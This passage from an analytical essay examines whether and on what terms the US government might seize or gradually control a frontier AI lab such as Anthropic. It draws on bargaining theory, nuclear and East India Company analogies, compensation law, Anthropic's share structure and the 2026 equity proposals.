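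Amodei had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally. He argues that if AI is that powerful, a company that controls it and sets conditions for the military is building a power base that could rival the military, which the United States cannot tolerate. In his view, either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about how its models are used to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei. He adds that he does not want Anthropic destroyed.

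The economics writer Noah Smith, a friend of Amodei's, agrees in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argues that a state must have a monopoly on force to function. Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs, and he sees no reason to treat an equally dangerous AI differently. He expects any state to try to seize control of frontier AI once the technology seems likely to become a weapon of mass destruction.

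These are good reasons to think a state would want control, but it might not get it in time. Thompson says current models are obviously not yet powerful enough to rival the US military, so the choice he describes between submission and destruction is mostly a future one. In his own example, the United States wanted to stop North Korea from getting nuclear weapons but failed, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

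Fearon's commitment problem also makes a lab's submission unreliable. A lab can agree to obey the state today, but it can't bind itself to keep obeying once it is the stronger of the two. If Thompson is right about where AI is heading, Anthropic's obedience would not have solved the government's problem.

Neither of his outcomes has happened so far. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions, the Pentagon moved to other suppliers, and the company carried on under Amodei. That suggests a state can tolerate a defiant lab while it has alternatives, but we can't infer from this what would happen if the state had none.

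### The private atomic bomb

*AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) turned the nuclear comparison into a story. Erik Torenberg isn't a neutral judge of Anthropic. He is an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm whose founders are among the largest donors to Leading the Future, and Anthropic supports the rival network.

The story is set in the summer of 1945, as President Truman prepares to invade Japan. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer calls him. In this version of history, Oppenheimer runs the McBombalds Corporation, a private company that sells fast food and weapons. It has just tested an atomic bomb, and two more are ready. Truman wants to buy them, but Oppenheimer won't let him drop them on cities. He offers a demonstration in an uninhabited area, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it over population centres. The company will keep its own bombs and can turn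 that switch off. Torenberg accepts that it isn't obvious what Truman should do, but says critics of government control must explain why someone else deserves the power.

The story illustrates a late takeover better than a timely one. Truman learns about the bombs from the man selling them, when it is too late to stop the company from getting them. He is still better placed than a president facing an AI lab would be, because a seized bomb still works a year later and two might be all he needs, while a seized model would soon be out of date.

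Truman also knows for certain that the bomb works. In summer 2026, the Cairo Review said AI might begin improving itself in less than a year, but did not expect a single event like the first atomic test. Without such an event, officials who wait for unmistakable proof might never get it.

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) rejects the comparison with a bomb and compares AI to industrialization, which had thousands of uses. He says free societies regulated particular dangerous products rather than giving governments a right to requisition factories. He agrees that private companies are not ideal guardians of superintelligence, but thinks the Pentagon isn't either.

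Patel's comparison suits most of what people do with AI today, but it would fit badly if one lab pulled far ahead of everyone else, because no factory owner ever had the only steam engines. A government that regulated only how people used AI might also give too little attention to a lab's own research.

### Hidden and misread capability

The preventive argument requires officials to know roughly how strong a lab is and how fast it is improving. Labs may exaggerate their progress to attract investors and customers, or play it down if they fear a takeover. Officials who have heard years of sales talk might not believe a true warning.

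Sometimes a rising power cannot reveal its strength even if it wants to. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his own side an even chance. Fearon explains that Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and revealing its plan to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A lab that had found a way to disable its government's military drones would have the same difficulty, because proving that it could do so would allow the military to fix the flaw.

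Secrecy can also cause a government to act against the wrong lab. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can choose to arm. If its rival can see everything it does, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and peace holds. If the state can arm in secret, it may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rival finds out. Knowing this, the rival may attack on weak evidence, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

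Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises Debs and Monteiro as finding that dangerously fast shifts in power nearly always come from a decision to build new military capabilities, not from uneven economic growth. A lab similarly decides whether to automate its research. If officials could see what the lab was doing, they might be able to stop the automation just by threatening a takeover. If they couldn't, they might seize a lab that was nowhere near being able to resist them.

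Better monitoring might not make a late takeover less likely, though. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches a rival's nuclear programme with imperfect information. Without a deal, the state waits until the programme seems about to succeed and then attacks, unless the rival surprises it by getting the bomb first. Bas and Coe conclude that better monitoring can even encourage the rival to build a bomb.

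The worked example shows one way monitoring can lead a government to take more risk. Suppose officials have an even chance of noticing that a lab is about to become decisive, early enough to take it over for the original 60. Waiting is then worthwhile until q reaches 75 percent, twice the earlier threshold. At that point they would still be late 37.5 percent of the time, the same as at the old threshold without monitoring. Monitoring makes them safer only if they don't wait longer because of it.

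### Divided officials and the fear of China

The simplest models treat the state as a single decision-maker. Powell also describes a state with two factions, where the faction in power may choose a war that leaves the country worse off, because winning improves its chances of staying in power. Divisions within a government therefore won't always delay a takeover, since a president could take over a lab early for similar reasons, particularly if its AI would be useful in the next election or against domestic opponents.

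More often, though, division would probably cause delay. Agencies that rely on a lab would ask for more time. The NSA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos while the rest of the Pentagon was expelling the company. A takeover would immediately cause problems such as lawsuits and resignations, while the danger it prevented might not have appeared until the next president's term. It could also frighten other companies. Noahpinion quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who says that the threats against Anthropic called private property itself into question and would put anyone who does business with the government under the same threat.

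Fear of China could lead officials either to seize the lab or to leave it alone. They may leave it alone if they think a seizure would slow it down and reduce the American lead. But if they think China is about to steal the lab's work or overtake it, they may decide that private management has failed. Officials who left the lab alone could therefore decide to seize it a few months later, even if it hadn't become any stronger relative to its own government.

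China might also react to a takeover. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. The Cairo Review warns that Washington and Beijing may each see the other's growing control over its labs as preparation for conflict. Another risk of acting early, then, is that an American president who took over a lab to keep it from challenging the government might persuade Beijing that the United States was building a weapon.

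### Why one lab and not all of them

The United States' dispute with Anthropic is weak evidence that the government would act preventively against a lab for being too strong, because it was treating Anthropic as a difficult supplier. If it had acted because it found powerful AI intolerable in private hands, it should have been equally worried about OpenAI and Google, yet it gave OpenAI a contract within hours of acting against Anthropic.

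A preventive takeover would have to be based on a lab's capabilities, even if the lab had cooperated with the government. That makes it hard to choose a target. Taking over only the leading lab might slow it down and let the next one overtake it. It would also give the remaining labs a reason to hide impressive results, for fear of being seized too. Taking over every frontier lab would avoid these problems, but it would unite the industry against the government and leave officials with no independent supplier if the project failed.

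The government would have the clearest case for taking over a single lab if that lab were far ahead of the others, but such a lab would also be the most likely to be able to resist by then.

### Four triggers and gradual control

The Cairo Review lists four triggers that could move Washington towards much firmer control, some more likely than others to come in time.

| Trigger | What it might look like | Would it come in time? |
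|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a recognised threshold | It finds unknown software flaws, makes biological weapons easier to build or does long research projects alone | Possibly. The Cairo Review sees Mythos as an early case |
| Officials lose sight of a lab's work | They miss a major training run or a jump in capability | Probably not, because by then they are already behind |
| The military depends on the models | AI becomes central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics | Probably, but dependence also makes a takeover more costly |
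| A geopolitical shock | China makes a breakthrough or builds frontier AI into its armed forces | Only by luck, since the timing depends on events abroad |

Any of these could happen without officials learning whether the lab could refuse an order. Officials might also choose a milder response than a takeover. The Cairo Review expects the United States to avoid direct ownership for as long as possible, because ownership would raise compensation, liability and constitutional questions that nobody could settle quickly. But it sees a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, which mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence, as an early sign of contingency planning.

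The Cairo Review predicts that soft nationalization will advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. Each dispute gives officials a reason to demand more information and more say over releases. If this continues, a president may never have to choose between seizing a lab and losing control of it.

Bargaining theory offers some support for this. Powell describes a result of Fearon's about two states bargaining over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the states keep adjusting the terms and never fight. A government and a lab might do the same, with the government gaining some oversight each time the lab's models improve. This bargaining can fail if power shifts suddenly by an amount that is large compared with what the two sides would lose by fighting. Automated research could cause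 such a shift within months.

Mild controls might also help officials find out what a lab intends. Yoder argues in *Hedging for Better Bets* that a declining state can learn more about a rising one through limited containment, because containment gives the rising state less reason to send dishonest signals. If a lab fought every inspection, officials would learn something useful about its intentions. But a lab that planned to resist later would have good reason to cooperate while it was weak, so officials could not infer much from years of obedience.

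Gradual government control would prevent a late takeover only if it covered the work that could give a lab decisive AI. The framework that the US government set up after June 2026 offers officials access to new models up to 30 days before release. But a lab could use a model to automate its own research for much longer than that before releasing it, or never release it.

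## What terms a lab could obtain

Even a sudden takeover would probably end in a settlement. The government would want the lab's staff to keep working, and the owners would want to keep some of their money, so both sides would lose by fighting to the end.

In the first invented example, control of the lab was worth 100 to the government, and an attempt with a 60 percent chance of success was worth 30 after subtracting what the government would lose by fighting. Suppose control is also worth 100 to the lab's leaders, who would keep it 40 percent of the time but lose 20 by fighting, so that fighting is worth 20 to them. A settlement that gives the government at least 30 and the lab at least 20 leaves neither side worse off than fighting. Those minimums total 50, so the two sides can bargain over the remaining 50.

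The table lists the main things they could trade.

| Term | What the lab might ask for | What the government might want | Could the lab tell if the government broke the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | The full market price in cash | A lower price, or payment over many years | Yes |
| Who runs the research | The present leaders and teams | Its own director and cleared staff | Yes |
| Limits on use | No mass surveillance or autonomous killing | Any lawful use | Probably not, once the model runs on classified systems |
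| Safety rules | Outside tests and a right to pause | Power to overrule a pause in an emergency | Only while its own staff are involved |
| Civilian sales | Freedom to sell to anyone | Approval of customers and first use of new models | Yes |
| Replacing executives | Only for serious misconduct | At any time | Yes |

People at the lab would disagree about which of these terms to fight for. An investor might accept any military use of the model at the right price, while a safety researcher might care much more about limits on its use than about the price. A government could exploit this by paying the owners well and conceding little else.

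Cash paid on the first day is the safest term for the lab, because the government can't easily take it back. Most other terms are promises about the future, and they face the commitment problem because the takeover makes the government the stronger side. If a lab hands over its weights in return for a ban on surveillance, it has little left to bargain with if a later president drops the ban. The lab would do better to keep something the government will need again. For instance, it could agree to deliver each new model only while the government respects the limits on the last one.

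### What compensation would cost

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). That is about two years of American defence spending. The government could borrow the money, but Congress would have to agree, and a debate over a sum that large would be very unlikely to stay secret.

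The government could not legally use the Defense Production Act to seize AI companies without payment, which is what the journalist Ackerman (2026) calls for in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. The Act no longer allows seizures, and the Constitution would still require compensation.

A government could try to lower a lab's price before buying it. If it banned the lab's newest model for six months, the shares would fall, and the government could then offer the new market price. American courts generally ignore a fall in value that the seizure itself caused, but the lab's lawyers would have to prove that the ban and the purchase were parts of one plan.

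### Bostrom's plan to settle the terms early

Bostrom's 2025 proposal, the open global investment model, is meant to set the terms long before a crisis. He imagines a publicly traded "AGI Corp" whose shares people and governments worldwide can buy, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. Some shares might carry one vote and others ten or a thousand. The company could reserve the shares with more votes for its founders and for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI.

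The US government would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell. Its leaders would repeat the promise from time to time and ideally write it into laws and treaties. If the government broke the promise, foreign holding companies and dispersed data centres would make a seizure harder.

Under the plan, politicians, wealthy families and pension funds that owned shares would have a reason to defend the company's property rights. Bostrom compares this to multinationals bringing in prominent local families as co-investors when they build expensive infrastructure in countries with unreliable courts. He also thinks wide ownership would be fairer than a national project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the United States. That argument might appeal to foreign governments, but it gives an American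 president little reason to leave the lab alone.

Anthropic's share sale was a small step towards wide ownership. It raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), about 6 percent of the $1.4 trillion valuation the company had hoped for. The company set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for small investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), so they got little more than 1 percent of the company at most. But many more people may soon own some of it through index funds and workplace pension plans.

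Shareholders have a strong reason to oppose confiscation but a much weaker one to oppose a takeover that pays them well. If the government offered 30 percent more than the market price, a pension fund might gladly sell. Wide ownership would then make a takeover more expensive but wouldn't prevent it.

Bostrom also leaves the government the power to stop the company from releasing a product, halt work on more advanced models until they met safety standards, and insist on vetting technical staff. If events moved very fast, he thinks officials might need to work inside the company or form a partnership with it. A government could therefore keep every promise about ownership and still gain the final say over the AI.

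### Whether pledges would bind a frightened government

A promise in an ordinary law is weak because a later Congress can repeal the law. A contract is somewhat stronger. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages because Congress had changed accounting rules that regulators had promised to a group of savings banks. But the ruling did not reverse the change, which had taken effect in 1989.

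The government has also broken a written promise to its own creditors. It had issued some bonds with clauses promising repayment in gold, and Congress cancelled those clauses in June 1933, during the Depression. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court decided that Congress had no power to break the promise, but that the bondholder who sued had not shown a loss and so could collect nothing extra.

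A pledge mainly increases the government's losses from attempting a takeover, because it would face larger damages claims and angrier allies. Suppose the pledge raises those losses from 30 to 40 in the invented example. An attempt is then worth 20 to the government instead of 30, so the lab can offer less generous terms and still avoid a takeover. If officials come to believe the lab could overthrow them, control might be worth 300 to them. An attempt would then be worth 140 even with the pledge, and the lab probably couldn't offer a deal that matches that.

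Pledges could still be useful earlier. Officials who oppose a takeover could cite them, and a lab that trusted them would have less reason to hide its results or move abroad.

An agreement that allowed a takeover on fixed terms might survive a crisis better than a promise never to attempt one. It could set the price at the average share price over the previous six months, guarantee the staff's pay, and give an outside body the right to inspect how the government uses the models. Frightened officials could take control without breaking such an agreement, so they would have less reason to abandon it. Limits on how the government uses the models would remain the hardest part to enforce.

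### The equity proposals of 2026

American politicians discussing government stakes in AI companies in 2026 talked mostly about sharing the profits. In April OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Trump administration discussed a plan for companies to donate shares to the government, and that industry sources expected stakes of 1 to 5 percent. On 5 June Trump told reporters that such a stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

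OpenAI later proposed giving the Trump administration a 5 percent stake. The talks were at an early stage in July, according to the Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders instead wanted the largest AI companies to pay a one-time tax of 50 percent in shares, which would go into a fund that distributed its gains to the public, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

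Anthropic had not entered "any conversations around equity", according to a person familiar with its government dealings quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*. A source elsewhere in the industry suspected that OpenAI wanted government support to avoid bankruptcy. Ma (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to Sanders's bill and warned about government stakes more generally.

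A donated stake could also insure a lab's owners against a seizure. Axios calculates that 2 percent of a company worth $3 trillion would be worth $60 billion, and a stake like that would give the government a reason to want the company to grow. Suppose the owners see a 10 percent chance that the government will take everything without paying. Giving away 5 percent of the company would be worthwhile if it cut that chance to about 5 percent. But the stake insures only the owners' money. A government that fears a coup will still intervene in the lab, even if that reduces its dividends.

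The rights attached to a stake can matter more than its size. The Trump administration has used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute. A single share with a veto over new releases or the choice of chief executive would give the government much more control over a lab than 5 percent of its ordinary shares.

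### Anthropic's two controlling shares

Anthropic's structure relies on shares of this kind. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the filing that the company published in October. Anthropic has five classes of shares, two of which consist of a single share each.

| Share | Who holds it | What it controls | Claim on profits |
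|---|---|---|---|
| Class F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything that shareholders decide | None |
| Class T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The choice of a majority of the board | None |
| Class A | The public, employees and founders | At most 49.9 percent of the vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
| Class N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one | Yes |

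This would stop a government that behaved like an ordinary investor. If it bought half of the Class A shares, it would have about 25 percent of the vote and could not remove any director. Even Sanders's tax would leave Anthropic's leaders in charge unless Congress also changed the voting rights.

A government could use its power to take property on just the two controlling shares. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that this might cost far less than the company's full value, because neither share earns anything. He expects a court to put some price on control, but perhaps well below $1.4 trillion. The other shareholders would keep their shares and might struggle to win compensation. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can put its mission ahead of their profits, and it warns them in its filing that the trust may act against their financial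 interests.

Porcaro calls this a fairly novel approach and expects it to lead to lawsuits and to engineers leaving. American courts usually base compensation on what the owner has lost, so the government would benefit if a court considered only the two shares. But the public shareholders could argue that the government had in effect taken the whole company and left them with shares worth little. A judge might agree, particularly if officials then stopped the company's commercial sales.

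The founders also need to stay together to keep control. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. A generous offer that divided the founders could therefore leave the decision largely to investors who wanted the money. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 days. The trust would still choose most of the board, so the government would also have to win over the trustees or seize their share.

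Seizing both shares would let officials replace the board and then the chief executive, but they would still need people who could operate the systems. The structure protects the lab well against shareholders and might delay a government while the courts decided what the government owed. It would not help the lab resist an order that the courts had upheld.

### How Britain took over the East India Company

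Britain once had to bring the East India Company, a private company with its own army, under control. The company began as a trading venture in 1600. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, and by 1803 it had roughly 200,000 soldiers. Many members of Parliament owned its shares or had relatives in its service.

The British state took it over in steps.

| Year | What the state gained | What the Company kept | What shareholders received |
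|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Access to its letters on revenue and war, and a say in choosing its top officials in India | Its army, its trade monopoly and daily government | A £1.4 million rescue loan for the Company, with dividends limited to 6 percent until it repaid |
| 1784 | The final say over war, diplomacy and revenue, through a Board of Control | Its trade and most appointments | Dividends of about 8 percent |
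| 1813 | An end to its monopoly of trade with India | The tea and China trade, and government under supervision | Dividends of about 10.5 percent |
| 1833 | An end to all its trading | The administration of India | A guaranteed 10.5 percent a year from Indian taxes |
| 1858 | Its territories and its army | Little except the job of paying dividends | The same guaranteed dividend |

The East India Company's friends in Parliament won it better terms but could not keep it independent. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed to hand its affairs to commissioners named by Parliament. The Company campaigned against the bill, King George III turned the House of Lords against it, and the government fell. The next prime minister, William Pitt, negotiated a milder law with the Company's directors. Under that law, passed in 1784, the directors kept the profitable right to appoint people to posts in India,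 but the state got the final say. The state took over the Company's territories 74 years later.

In 1874 the British government bought out the East India Company's shareholders at £200 for every £100 of stock. Someone who had held £100 of stock since 1834 had also received about £420 in dividends. Indian taxpayers bore the cost, so Parliament could be generous without charging British voters. An American government would have to pay a lab's owners with money raised at home, although it could use the lab's future profits.

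The East India Company's army gave it little protection in London. The troops were months away by sea, their British officers had no wish to fight the Crown, and the directors lived within reach of Parliament. The Company also needed a new charter every 20 years or so, which gave politicians a regular chance to change its terms. American labs don't have to renew their charters, but a government could use contracts and release approvals to impose new terms in a similar way.

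The comparison is weakest on speed. Britain could take 85 years because the Company was not about to become stronger than the state. A lab that automated its research might change the balance of power in months. The Company's wealth also came mainly from land and taxes, which its staff could not take with them. When the Crown took over the army, thousands of European soldiers protested being transferred without a new enlistment payment, and about 10,000 chose to go home. Britain had other soldiers to replace them, but a government that seized a lab might not have other researchers who could improve its models.

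### If the lab runs out of money

Britain got its first real hold on the East India Company in 1773 because the Company needed a loan. A lab that could not pay its bills would be in a similar position. In an August 2026 proposal on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) call for the government to turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public agencies if investors decide that the two companies will never make enough money.

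They would split each company in two. Congress would oversee a research organisation similar to the national laboratories, while local or regional bodies would run the data centres like electricity or water utilities. Executives and investors would get no generous payoff. The government would bring researchers' pay into line with civil service pay, and anyone who objected could leave.

The government could be this strict because the owners would have little to lose by accepting. It treated General Motors similarly in 2009, when it put about $50 billion into the carmaker and took 61 percent of the reorganised business. The old shareholders got almost nothing, and the administration forced out the chief executive.

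The government would have less power over the researchers. A bankrupt lab's engineers might still have offers from Google or Meta, so if the government cut their pay to civil-service levels, it could lose its chance of building a better model. Schneier and Sanders accept that some would leave. That may be tolerable for a public service that doesn't need to lead the world, but a government trying to stay ahead of China would probably have to pay market salaries even if it paid the investors nothing.

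A lab could also develop decisive AI while in financial trouble. It might spend so much on compute that it needed new money every few months, and investors could panic just as its research succeeded. If a rival or a cloud company also wanted to buy the lab, its owners could auction it, unless the government blocked the sale. Without another buyer, the government could offer to pay the lab's debts in return for the final say over the lab, and the lab's leaders could refuse only if they could keep the computers running without paying for them.
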